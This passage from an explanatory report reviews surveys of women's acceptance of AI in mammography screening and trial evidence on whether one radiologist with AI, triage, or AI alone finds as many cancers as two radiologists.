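But doubt can't be the whole explanation. In the Dallas survey, 76 women thought AI was better than a radiologist at detecting breast cancer, but only 23 of all the women surveyed were comfortable with AI alone. So at least 53 of the 76, or 70%, thought AI was better and still weren't comfortable with it reading their mammograms alone.

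To remove accuracy as a factor, Busch and colleagues asked the hospital patients to suppose that AI and doctors were about equally accurate. Of the 12,652 who answered, 72.9% wanted AI and physicians to make the diagnosis together, with the physicians having the final say. Another 13.6% wanted the two to have equal authority, and 2.5% wanted the AI to have the final say. Only 6.6% chose physicians alone, and 4.4% chose AI alone.

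About half of these patients were men, and they were considering diagnosis in general, not screening, but their answers are still informative. Assuming equal accuracy, they preferred physicians alone only slightly more than AI alone. They had a much stronger preference about who should decide when the two work together, with 72.9% choosing the physician and 2.5% choosing the AI. If patients accepted the premise of equal accuracy, accuracy cannot explain that gap.

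The popularity of combining AI with radiologists suggests a third explanation, which most of these surveys can't separate from the other two. A woman may believe that AI is more accurate than a radiologist but that the two together are more accurate than either alone, in which case she wants to keep the radiologist for the sake of accuracy. Women in the Australian experiment were told how accurate the AI was, but not how accurate the whole arrangement was, so they had to guess what two radiologists would add to a very good AI. They could reasonably guess that the radiologists would add something, though whether they do has to be tested in trials.

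### When accuracy outweighs a person

The range of accuracy levels an experiment offers also affects how important accuracy appears. A US experiment seems to contradict the Australian result, because accuracy had a larger effect than a human presence. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults in December 2024 and January 2025 to choose between imaginary visits about a skin rash. A clinician's presence raised the chance of choosing a visit by 18.4 percentage points. An AI better than a specialist raised it by 32.5 points.

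But the 32.5-point gain was measured against an AI worse than a general practitioner. An AI as good as a general practitioner already gained 19.1 of those points. Improving it from there to better than a specialist added 13.4, less than the clinician added. People cared more about avoiding a bad AI than about making a decent one excellent.

Even the weakest AI in the Australian survey was better than three-quarters of radiologists, a level near the top of the US survey's range. The Australian range is more relevant to screening, since no programme is likely to propose an AI that reads worse than its staff. It also means that the "AI averse" women were rejecting an AI that the survey described as better than most of the radiologists they wanted to keep.

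Seeing a clinician in person about a rash is also different from having a cancer screen read by a radiologist whom the patient never meets. Bracic and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in how they weighed the features, although women trusted all the AI visits less.

Together, the experiments make it likely that women would widely accept one radiologist plus AI if it were more accurate, since even the "AI averse" Australians would give up one radiologist for a large enough gain in accuracy. Some women object to AI alone because they doubt its accuracy, and trials could reassure them, but the Dallas and Dublin answers suggest that these women are a minority of those who object.

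## Which women accept AI, and does learning about it change their minds?

Women who have more education, or who say they know a lot about AI, are more likely to accept it in mammography, at least when a radiologist is involved. Survey results differ on whether these women are also more willing to accept AI alone. Learning about AI seems to raise support, but the evidence comes from two small Australian studies with no comparison group.

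Surveys usually report differences between groups as odds ratios. The odds of agreeing are the number of women who agree divided by the number who do not. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. If half of one group agrees, an odds ratio of 2.05 means that 67% of the other group does, and a ratio of 0.38 means that 28% does. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ranges in brackets below are 95% confidence intervals, and if a range includes 1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

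### Education, knowledge and interest in AI

In the 2023 Dallas survey, Ozcan and colleagues found that women with more than a college degree had 2.05 times the odds of agreeing to AI reading their mammogram (1.31 to 3.20), and women who reported more knowledge of AI had 2.31 times the odds (1.51 to 3.53). Most of those who agreed presumably expected a radiologist to read it too, because so few women in the survey were comfortable with AI alone.

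Neither group was clearly more likely to think AI detected cancer better than a radiologist, so their greater acceptance may have had less to do with belief in its accuracy than with feeling at ease with the technology.

The difference was larger in the 2022 Norwegian survey. Holen and colleagues report that the 11% of women who described their knowledge of AI as extensive had 6.8 times the odds of trusting the AI's independent assessment (5.7 to 8.3). The share who trusted it differed by a smaller factor than the odds. Of all respondents, 20.6% said they would be confident in a clear result from AI alone. If that is the same measure of trust, and the comparison is with all the other women, then about 57% of the women who reported extensive knowledge trusted the AI, compared with about 16% of the others.

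Even so, few of the women with extensive knowledge wanted AI to work alone. About 40 women in the whole survey preferred this, so even if all of them had extensive knowledge, they would make up only about 5% of that group.

*Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a 2024 Dublin survey, treated education and interest in AI as separate factors. It used a measure similar to the odds ratio to compare the number of patients who agreed, or who disagreed, to the number who were neutral. In this clinic, AI used alongside a radiologist would usually be an extra check.

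| Dublin patients compared | Arrangement | Agreeing rather than neutral | Disagreeing rather than neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further education or a degree, against school only | Radiologist and AI | 2.33 (1.75 to 3.12) | 1.50 (1.01 to 2.21) |
| | AI alone | 1.22 (0.79 to 1.88) | 2.10 (1.58 to 2.80) |
| Strong interest in AI, against none | Radiologist and AI | 10.81 (5.76 to 20.27) | 0.51 (0.19 to 1.41) |
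| | AI alone | 9.24 (4.10 to 20.80) | 0.56 (0.35 to 0.89) |

Better-educated patients were less often neutral, so it helps to compare the groups by their ratio of agreement to disagreement, which leaves out neutral answers. For a radiologist and AI together, this ratio was about 60% higher among better-educated patients than among the others, but for AI alone it was about 40% lower.

Patients with a strong interest in AI were more favourable to both arrangements. Because the analysis adjusted for education and interest together, they seem to have opposite effects on views of AI alone. This may help explain the Norwegian result, since women who call their knowledge of AI extensive may be enthusiasts who would trust it more whatever their education.

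In Stockholm and the Netherlands, education had the opposite association with acceptance of AI alone. Better-educated Stockholm women were more likely to prefer the computer, and Carter and colleagues report that Dutch women who considered a human check necessary tended to have less education. The Stockholm women were told that the computer would perform well, and better-educated Dublin patients were also more willing to give up the radiologist when asked to suppose that AI was more accurate. Education may therefore make women more demanding of proof but more willing to accept AI once they have it. This would not explain the Dutch result, because the Dutch women were given no assurance of accuracy.

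### Can women judge their own knowledge?

Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of what women know. In the 2021 Milan survey, women with a degree had 0.31 times the odds (0.20 to 0.46) of saying they had an accurate idea of how medicine uses AI, compared with women who had left education after elementary or middle school. The graduates may have been more aware of how much they did not know. In Norway, by contrast, women with more education were more confident in AI, as were women who rated their own knowledge higher.

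The Milan graduates also had stronger opinions in both directions. Pesapane and colleagues asked women what they thought of introducing AI in medicine. Compared with the least educated women, graduates had 2.93 times the odds of calling it positive rather than useless, and 4.69 times the odds of calling it alarming rather than useless. The abstract cites the 4.69 as evidence that educated women had better opinions of AI, but in the results table that figure is for "alarming". Graduates were also less willing to let AI choose which mammograms radiologists report first (odds ratio 0.47).

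### Black and Hispanic women's worries about bias

In the Dallas survey, the odds of agreeing to have AI read their mammogram were 0.38 times as high for Black women as for White women (interval 0.22 to 0.65). The odds ratios for Hispanic women (0.61) and Asian women (0.63) were also below 1, but their intervals included 1, so the survey does not establish that either group differs from White women.

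In the whole sample, 63.2% of women worried about bias. This worry was more common among Black women (odds ratio 4.31, interval 1.50 to 12.39) and Hispanic women (3.32, interval 1.15 to 9.61) than among White women. Both groups were probably more worried, but the intervals are too wide to show by how much. The comparisons did not adjust for other factors, so differences in education or income could account for part of the gaps.

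Black women were not clearly less likely than White women to think AI was better than a radiologist at detecting cancer (0.85, 0.49 to 1.49), but they were more worried about privacy and misuse of their medical information (2.87). A woman who believes AI is accurate on average may still suspect that it will be less accurate for her or that someone will misuse her data, and average trial results would not resolve either concern.

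### Does the AI work equally well for all ethnic groups?

The worry about bias has some basis, mainly in evidence on false alarms. Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024, *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*) ran an FDA-approved AI on the mammograms of 4,855 US women who remained free of cancer for two years. The odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women (1.2 to 1.8), and 0.7 times as high for Asian women as for White women (0.5 to 0.9). If the AI wrongly flagged 10% of White women, for example, it would wrongly flag about 14% of Black women.

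If AI read the mammograms alone, those extra false alarms would become extra recalls. A radiologist and arbitrators could dismiss some of them. Because none of these women had cancer, the study cannot show whether the AI missed more cancers in any group.

A study of software from Hologic, a maker of mammography machines, did include cancers. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hologic promotes research on AI breast cancer detection*, the researchers selected 7,519 examinations, a third of them with cancer. Sensitivity was 88.6% in Black women and 91.5% in Hispanic women, a difference that could be due to chance. Black women had the highest specificity of the groups compared, so this study did not repeat the finding of more false alarms.

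The largest US evidence comes from clinics where radiologists used AI. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) compared 370,692 examinations from before the workflow was introduced with 208,891 from after. In the new workflow, one radiologist read each mammogram with AI support, and a breast specialist reviewed any mammogram that the radiologist had cleared but the AI still flagged as suspicious.

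| Women | Rise in cancers found | Extra cancers found per 1,000 examinations | Extra recalls per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.4% | 0.91 | 5.9 |
| Hispanic | 21.8% | 0.73 | 9.9 |
| White | 21.8% | 1.23 | 4.8 |

The proportional gains in detection were almost equal. The number of extra recalls for each extra cancer found looks less equal, at about four among White women, six or seven among Black women and 14 among Hispanic women. Some of this difference is expected, because breast cancer was less common among the Black and Hispanic women screened. The differences may also be due to chance, since the AI's effect did not vary significantly by ethnicity once the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and the radiologist.

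Seven of the nine authors worked for DeepHealth, which makes the AI. In the study, radiologists made the decisions and a second person checked some of them, so the results are reassuring about AI support in US clinics but not about AI used alone.

UK studies have found no clear disadvantage for ethnic minorities either. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, two human readers found 9.9 cancers per 1,000 examinations of White women and 8.0 per 1,000 of non-White women. When the AI replaced the second reader wherever it agreed with the first, the rates were 9.6 and 7.9, so the gap did not widen. The ethnicity data came from one London programme, and the comparison grouped Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity women together, which could hide differences between them.

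Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared Google's AI with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms. They found no notable differences by ethnicity or by how deprived a woman's neighbourhood was. The AI flagged Asian women somewhat too often, mainly at thresholds that the study did not use. That is the opposite of the US result for Asian women, so a bias in one AI product cannot be assumed in another. ("Asian" may also describe quite different populations in the two countries.)

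The main weakness of these studies is the small number of cancers in minority groups. Among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity in the Google study, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's. At the study's overall cancer rate, a group of that size would include about 20 cancers, so the AI would have missed about one more than the first reader. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which covered 45,602 UK women, also found no notable differences, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers.

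Black and Hispanic women have reason to ask how well a particular AI works for them. There is evidence that at least one product gives Black women more false alarms when it reads mammograms without a radiologist. Studies have not produced good evidence that AI misses more of Black women's cancers, but they are too small to rule that out.

### Age, screening history and family history

Age has no consistent effect. In Dallas, age made no difference to whether women agreed to have AI read their mammogram, although older women worried more about bias. In Dublin, patients aged 50 to 69 were more likely than those under 40 to accept a radiologist and AI together rather than be neutral (1.55), and also to reject AI alone rather than be neutral (1.59). In Milan, women in their fifties and seventies were much more willing than women in their forties to let AI choose which mammograms radiologists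 reported first, but the difference was unclear for women in their sixties.

Studies also differ on how earlier screening affects acceptance. Milan women at their first screening had 3.89 times the odds of letting AI choose the order (1.40 to 10.78). In Dallas, earlier screening had no clear effect, but only 41 of the women were there for the first time. Popic and colleagues reported that Australian women who had not attended screening in the past four years seemed more cautious about AI than those who had. Some of them may have doubted screening itself, so they are not comparable with women who have just started.

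A history of abnormal mammograms also made no clear difference to acceptance in Dallas, but it did affect what women would do if the radiologist and the AI disagreed. After adjustment for age, race, education and knowledge of AI, women with such a history had 4.41 times the odds of going for more tests if only the radiologist found a problem, and 10.69 times the odds if only the AI did. The confidence interval for the second figure is wide (2.47 to 46.29) because so few women in either group would refuse the tests.

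Family history had a similar effect. Dallas women whose mother, sister or daughter had had breast cancer were not clearly more or less willing to accept AI, and the same was true of Dublin patients with a family history. But the Dallas women had 3.02 times the odds of wanting a radiologist to check a mammogram that AI had flagged, and 1.91 times the odds of wanting AI to check one that a radiologist had flagged. Women who feel at higher risk may want more checking, whether by a radiologist or by AI.

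Ozcan and colleagues tested many characteristics for associations with many answers, so a few of their significant results probably arose by chance. Carter and colleagues conclude that subgroup analyses in the Dutch and Milan surveys do not clearly show who accepts AI. Women's attitudes may be more informative. Dutch women who considered a human check necessary were more likely to value personal interaction and to doubt that AI was efficient. In the Australian choice experiment, Pearce and colleagues identified three preference groups from the women's choices rather than their age or education.

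### What happened when women learned more

Teaching women about AI raised their support for it in two Australian studies, as would be expected if knowledge causes acceptance. In *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms*, 50 women filled in a questionnaire before and after a 2021 online discussion that began with a video and slides. Afterwards, they rated their knowledge of AI higher and were more supportive of its use in breast screening.

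In the 2022 dialogue groups, Carter and colleagues measured women's self-rated knowledge and their support for AI reading mammograms before the videos, after them and after the discussion. Knowledge rose after the videos and again after the discussion, and support also increased over the study. This change is more convincing than a comparison between educated and less educated women, because mostly the same women answered each time. But some did not answer every questionnaire, and there was no control group. Women may also have become more positive because they enjoyed the discussion or wanted to please the researchers.

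The content of the information matters too. Women in the 2021 groups repeated the video's point that AI does not get bored, tired or distracted. A video that began with false alarms and missed cancers might have had a different effect.

The women in the 2022 groups became more supportive of AI overall but still rejected AI alone. After discussion in the 2021 groups, accurate answers and being able to talk to a person became more important to women in most groups, while quick answers and lower costs became less important. If a programme explained AI well, women might therefore support it more and also insist more firmly on human involvement.

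A randomised experiment is a better test of cause and effect. The US experiment by Robertson and colleagues was randomised, but it tested only a doctor's claim that AI was more accurate, and that claim had a modest effect. Participants did not learn how the AI worked or where it might fail. For mammography, researchers could randomly give some women a balanced explanation of the AI and others only the usual screening leaflet, then ask both groups about each reading arrangement.

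The Dublin researchers think education will be important to ensure that patients accept AI, and suggest questioning patients before and after a short education programme. But better-educated patients in their own study were more opposed to AI used alone, which gives some reason to doubt that education would increase acceptance of that use. Carter and colleagues object to the aim of getting patients to accept AI. They argue that researchers should help women form considered views rather than look for ways to make people trust AI.

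Women may also learn about AI by using it. Of the women surveyed in Dallas in 2023, 76.5% reported little or no knowledge of AI, and some of them have probably used a chatbot since. Reviews that Carter and colleagues summarise suggest people's experience of technology influences their views on AI in healthcare. Everyday use could make AI reading of mammograms seem more normal or make women more aware of AI's mistakes. The Norwegian, Dallas and Dublin surveys cannot show which effect is stronger, because each questioned women only once.

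## Does one radiologist with AI find as many cancers as two radiologists?

In the best studies so far, both from Sweden, one radiologist with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. It is less certain how much women gain from the extra cancers found. The evidence is much weaker for the arrangements women like least, in which nobody looks at some or all of the mammograms.

Five studies have tested AI during real screening, each with a different reading arrangement.

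| Study | Reading with AI | Compared with | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One radiologist for most women, two for the highest-risk, all with AI support | Two radiologists | 6.4 against 5.0 | 2.2% against 2.0% (interim result) |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Stockholm | One radiologist plus AI | Two radiologists | 4.7 against 4.5 | 4% fewer |
| PRAIM, Germany | Two radiologists, one or both with AI support | Two radiologists | 6.7 against 5.7 | 3.7% against 3.8% |
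| AI-STREAM, South Korea | One radiologist with AI support | One radiologist | 5.7 against 5.0 | No clear change |
| AITIC, Spain | No human reader for the lowest-risk two-thirds | Usual reading | 7.3 against 6.3 | 5.5% against 4.8% |

Averaging these results makes little sense. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and estimated that 13% more cancers were found with AI, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The review advises against using this estimate because the three studies addressed different questions.

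### The Swedish randomised trial

MASAI is the strongest of the five because it was randomized. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading, so the two groups should have differed only in how their mammograms were read.

Two radiologists read a mammogram only if the AI gave it the top score of 10, so about nine in ten women had a single human reader. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks. At least one radiologist saw every image, and the AI could neither clear a woman nor recall her.

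In results published in 2025, radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group (confidence interval 9% to 51%) and made 44.2% fewer readings. False alarms did not increase significantly, according to the systematic review.

These results support combining AI assistance with triage in which only one radiologist reads lower-risk women's mammograms. They don't show how much each part contributed. Removing a radiologist should not by itself increase the number of cancers found, so the gain presumably came from the AI's marks and from radiologists knowing which mammograms were high-risk.

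MASAI also differs from the radiologist-plus-AI model in what happens when the radiologist and the AI disagree. If the single radiologist dismissed an AI mark on a mammogram with a score of 8, the woman got a negative result. In the radiologist-plus-AI model, a positive AI reading would have sent her case to arbitration.

Denmark has reported similar gains from a comparable arrangement, in which one radiologist reads the low-risk mammograms and two read the rest. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women, and reading work fell by a third. But these figures come from two different periods, and other things may have changed between them.

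### Why finding more cancers is not enough

The detection rate counts all cancers equally, regardless of how much finding them helps the women who have them. Some cancers that AI helps to find might otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, and finding them early could spare women harsher treatment or save their lives. Others might have been found at the next screening without much harm from the delay. Some might never have caused any problems, so treating them was unnecessary (overdiagnosis).

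Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening, help show whether the extra cancers found with AI are dangerous. The number of interval cancers should fall if AI finds dangerous cancers that radiologists would have missed, and barely change if the extra cancers are mostly harmless.

The question matters because many of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Only some DCIS becomes invasive. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises an interim analysis of MASAI's first 80,033 women, which found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without. Of the 41 extra cancers, 22 were in situ and 19 were invasive.

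*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading in MASAI. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18.

The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI is not worse by more than an agreed margin, in this case 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval, 18%, falls just inside that margin. This result makes it unlikely that AI led to more than about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women.

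Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes a 12% reduction in interval cancers with AI. That is the best single estimate, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

Per 1,000 women, AI led to about 1.4 more cancers found and 0.2 fewer interval cancers. If both estimates were exact, only about one in seven of the extra cancers would have appeared as interval cancers without AI, and the rest would have been found at a later screening or never. The interval-cancer estimate is so imprecise that the true share could be much higher, or zero.

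Gommers and colleagues also report higher sensitivity with AI, 80.5% against 73.8%, a statistically significant difference. Finding a harmless cancer at screening raises sensitivity just as finding a dangerous one does, so the higher sensitivity is not independent proof of benefit.

Sensitivity for invasive cancer was higher with AI, so the gain did not come only from DCIS. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread locally to a similar stage (38 against 48), and fewer of the types that tend to be more aggressive (43 against 59). All three differences favour the AI group, but they are descriptive comparisons rather than formal tests.

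If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, the next screening round should find fewer in the same women. If the total number found with AI stays higher over several rounds, some of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants studies of future rounds and cost-effectiveness before drawing conclusions about long-term benefits and risks, according to The ASCO Post.

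### When AI replaces one of two radiologists

The 2023 ScreenTrustCAD study by Dembrower and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. Two radiologists and an AI each read every mammogram from about 55,000 women screened at a Stockholm hospital. The radiologists could not see the AI's result. Any of the three could send a case to a consensus meeting (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

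The researchers then calculated that one radiologist plus AI would have caught 261 cancers, and two radiologists would have caught 250. The confidence interval for the difference runs from no gain to 9% more cancers, so one radiologist plus AI was very unlikely to be much worse and may have been slightly better. This combination would also have led to 4% fewer recalls.

This design preserves the independent human judgement that some women want. But the radiologists knew that a colleague would read the same mammogram. A radiologist who is the only human reader might read more carefully or recall more women to be safe. The study also covered only one hospital and one AI product, Lunit's Insight, according to AuntMinnie.

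In 2006 and 2007, UK researchers compared double reading with one reader using an older kind of detection software in 28,204 women. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, gives almost identical detection rates for the trial, 7.02 per 1,000 with the software and 7.06 with two readers. But recall was higher with the software, at 3.9% against 3.4%. If that older trial is a fair guide, one reader with software could already match two readers on detection 20 years ago, but it was harder to do so without more false alarms. ScreenTrustCAD's lower recall rate is therefore as important as its extra 11 cancers.

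Replacing a radiologist with AI can also create more disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which used past mammograms from two UK centres, the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 7.6% to 11.6%. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the share more than doubled.

The researchers estimated that reading time would still fall by about 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. Applying that assumption to their counts gives a reduction of about a third. Kelly and colleagues got a similar figure, 32%, when they simulated Google's AI as the second reader in UK screening. The AI also could not process 8.7% of the cases at the two centres, so two people would still need to read those.

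In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, cancer detection rose by 17.7%, far more than in ScreenTrustCAD. Simulations on past mammograms can overestimate the gain, because nobody knows for certain what arbitrators would have done with a case that only the AI flagged. ScreenTrustCAD's smaller gain is the safer estimate, since people in that study actually dealt with the AI's flags.

### When AI supports the radiologists

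PRAIM was much larger than the Swedish studies, but two radiologists still read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used software from the German company Vara, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper.

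The software tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal" before the radiologist opened them. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group and changed their assessment for 1,077. Of these women, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer, so 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalls in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be slightly too strong, since the other radiologist could have flagged some of them.

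Overall, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), or one more cancer per 1,000 women. That increase consisted of 0.6 cases of DCIS and about 0.4 invasive cancers per 1,000, and the rise in invasive cancer could be due to chance. Interval-cancer data are therefore even more important for PRAIM than they were for MASAI, and the researchers plan to follow the women for two to three years.

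PRAIM's main weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms it had tagged "normal" and then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers adjusted their analysis for this.

Before the correction, the AI group had more recalls (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), and afterwards it had slightly fewer (37.4 against 38.3). When the researchers ran the corrected analysis on a placebo comparison with no real AI effect, it showed almost no difference in detection. That is reassuring, though a randomised trial would not have needed the correction.

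PRAIM shows that AI can help two radiologists find more cancers. It did not measure how much work the AI saved, although radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on untagged ones.

AI-STREAM is more relevant to countries with single reading, such as the United States. It followed about 24,500 women in South Korea's national programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI than without it, and recall did not change significantly. This is good news for women like those in the Dallas survey. But the study did not include a comparison with two radiologists, so it does not show that one radiologist with AI finds as many cancers as two.

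Programmes can also keep both radiologists and have AI look for cancers they missed. In Hungary, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) found in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* that this could add 0.7 to 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women. In the GEMINI study in Scotland, the AI flagged 1,345 women whom two radiologists had cleared. De Vries and colleagues report that human readers reviewed these cases again and recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer. That is roughly one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened, with about 120 extra reviews for each.

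### When nobody reads the lowest-risk mammograms

The Spanish AITIC trial tested the kind of triage that the Australian women disagreed about. AI cleared the lowest-risk two-thirds of mammograms, and radiologists read only the rest. Their workload fell by 63.6%, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Two radiologists seem to have read each remaining mammogram, because a single reader would have brought the reduction above 80%.

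In the trial run by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women screened, but recall also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. For each extra cancer found, about seven more women were recalled, six of whom did not have cancer. The researchers concluded that a partly automated workflow is feasible.

It is reasonable to call the new workflow feasible, but all the cancers it found were in the third of mammograms that people read. Total detection can therefore rise even if the AI misses cancers in the other two-thirds, including some that the old system might have found. Interval cancers matter more here than when a person reads every mammogram, because a radiologist can't correct the AI when it wrongly clears one.

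In PRAIM, German radiologists found cancer in 20 of the roughly 155,000 women in the AI group whose mammograms the AI had tagged "normal". Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if nobody had read those mammograms. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers, but detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard double reading, and recalls 15% lower.

Those 20 may be an underestimate. In the comparison group, where the radiologists could not see the tag, they found 25 cancers among about 107,000 mammograms tagged "normal", nearly twice the rate. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomised, but radiologists may have looked less closely at mammograms the AI had already tagged normal.

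The number of missed cancers also depends on where the programme sets the threshold and which version of the AI it uses. Yao and Chae report that in a Norwegian study of past digital breast tomosynthesis exams (a three-dimensional form of mammography), triage could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In a programme that finds 60 cancers per 10,000 women, that would mean missing one or two of the 60.

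*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, another Norwegian study, tested the version of the AI used in MASAI. That version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, while a newer version did so for 93.5%. In MASAI, a radiologist still read the mammograms with lower scores. A programme that left those mammograms unread could miss about one in eight of the cancers radiologists now find if it used the older version, or one in 15 if it used the newer one. MASAI's good results therefore cannot justify removing the one radiologist who reads them.

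So this form of triage can find more cancers overall even though it misses some that a radiologist would have found. A programme might reasonably accept that trade-off if many more women benefited than lost out. The Australian women who wanted a person to look at every mammogram were rejecting that trade-off, and a higher average detection rate does not show that they were wrong.

### Has anyone tested AI alone?

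In ScreenTrustCAD's "single reading by AI" comparison, the AI alone caught about five fewer cancers than the 250 caught by two radiologists, a difference of 2% (interval from 7% fewer to 4% more). This is the best prospective result for AI without a radiologist as first reader.

The study shows that the AI could pick out about as many women with cancer as two radiologists could. It was not a full test of AI alone, because people at a consensus meeting decided whether to recall the women the AI flagged, so the study does not show what would happen if all of them were recalled.

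In GEMINI, the AI served as an extra reader and flagged 1,345 women, of whom people recalled only 55. If the AI had made the decision, it would have recalled the other 1,290 too, more than a tenth of all the women in the study. A programme using AI alone would set a stricter threshold to avoid so many recalls, but the AI would then find fewer cancers.

The right threshold can also differ between hospitals. In Kelly and colleagues' study of past UK mammograms, Google's AI found more cancers than the first human reader, with a similar rate of false alarms. When they ran the same AI live at 12 sites, without letting it affect any woman's care, its scores had shifted and they had to reset the threshold. A badly set threshold would probably first cause extra arbitrations when a radiologist reads alongside the AI, but it could directly cause unnecessary recalls or missed cancers when the AI reads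 alone.

Good results with AI support, or with triage to one human reader, therefore don't show that AI alone is safe. Those results depended partly on people finding some cancers that the AI had missed and dismissing many of its false alarms. How reliably radiologists do this when they can see the AI's advice is a separate question.

### The UK's EDITH trial

The EDITH trial should provide much stronger evidence on whether AI can replace one of two readers. Recruitment began in November 2026, about six months later than planned. The trial has £10 million in funding, according to CNA, and will run at about 30 screening centres.

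According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, each clinic day will be randomly assigned to one of three arrangements:

| Group | Who reads the mammogram | When readers see the AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | Two human readers | No AI |
| AI replaces the second reader | One human reader, then AI | After the human reader has looked |
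| Triage | One human reader if the AI's score is low, two if it is high | Before they decide |

Disagreements go to human arbitration in every group. In the triage group, all mammograms with a very high AI score also go to arbitration, even if the human readers see nothing wrong. At least one person looks at every woman's images, so EDITH will not test AI alone or triage in which no human reads low-risk women's mammograms.

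EDITH improves on earlier trials in several ways. It tests both replacement and triage in the same programme, although the main analysis compares each with current practice, not with the other. Each centre will use one AI product randomly chosen from those approved for the trial, so the results will not depend on a single company's software. With about 220,000 women in each group, four times as many as in MASAI, the trial should also measure interval cancers far more precisely.

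To count as better, an AI arrangement must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, about the gain in MASAI's interim results, and cause no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. By that standard, AITIC's seven extra recalls per 1,000 would have been too many.

Katharine Halliday, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, welcomed the money in *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*, but said that "expert clinical oversight will be essential" and that AI must be acceptable to patients. The college warned in November 2026 that EDITH will not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists, and the timetable supports this. Recruitment is due to continue until November 2028, and the first analysis will cover only detection and recall. Because screenings are three years apart, the full count of interval cancers cannot be ready before the end of 2031.

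## Does a radiologist catch the AI's mistakes?

Radiologists often don't catch a cancer that the AI has missed if they can see that it found nothing. In experiments, they miss many such cancers that they catch when reading unaided. They are better at dismissing the AI's false alarms, but they also dismiss some correct alarms.

### Why a second opinion has to be independent

A second reader's accuracy alone doesn't show how much they add, because the two readers may miss the same cancers. Suppose a programme screens 100 women who have cancer, and each of its two readers misses 20 of the cancers. If their errors are independent, the second reader misses 20% of the 20 cancers the first one missed, so only four go undetected. If the second reader tends to follow the first and misses half of those 20, ten go undetected. If the second reader always follows the first, all 20 go undetected.

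A radiologist and an AI will inevitably miss some of the same cancers, because certain cancers are hard for anyone to see. In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that one of the two had scored the mammogram negative in 23% of the cancers found at screening. On average, a single reader would have missed half of those, or about one in nine of the cancers that the pair found.

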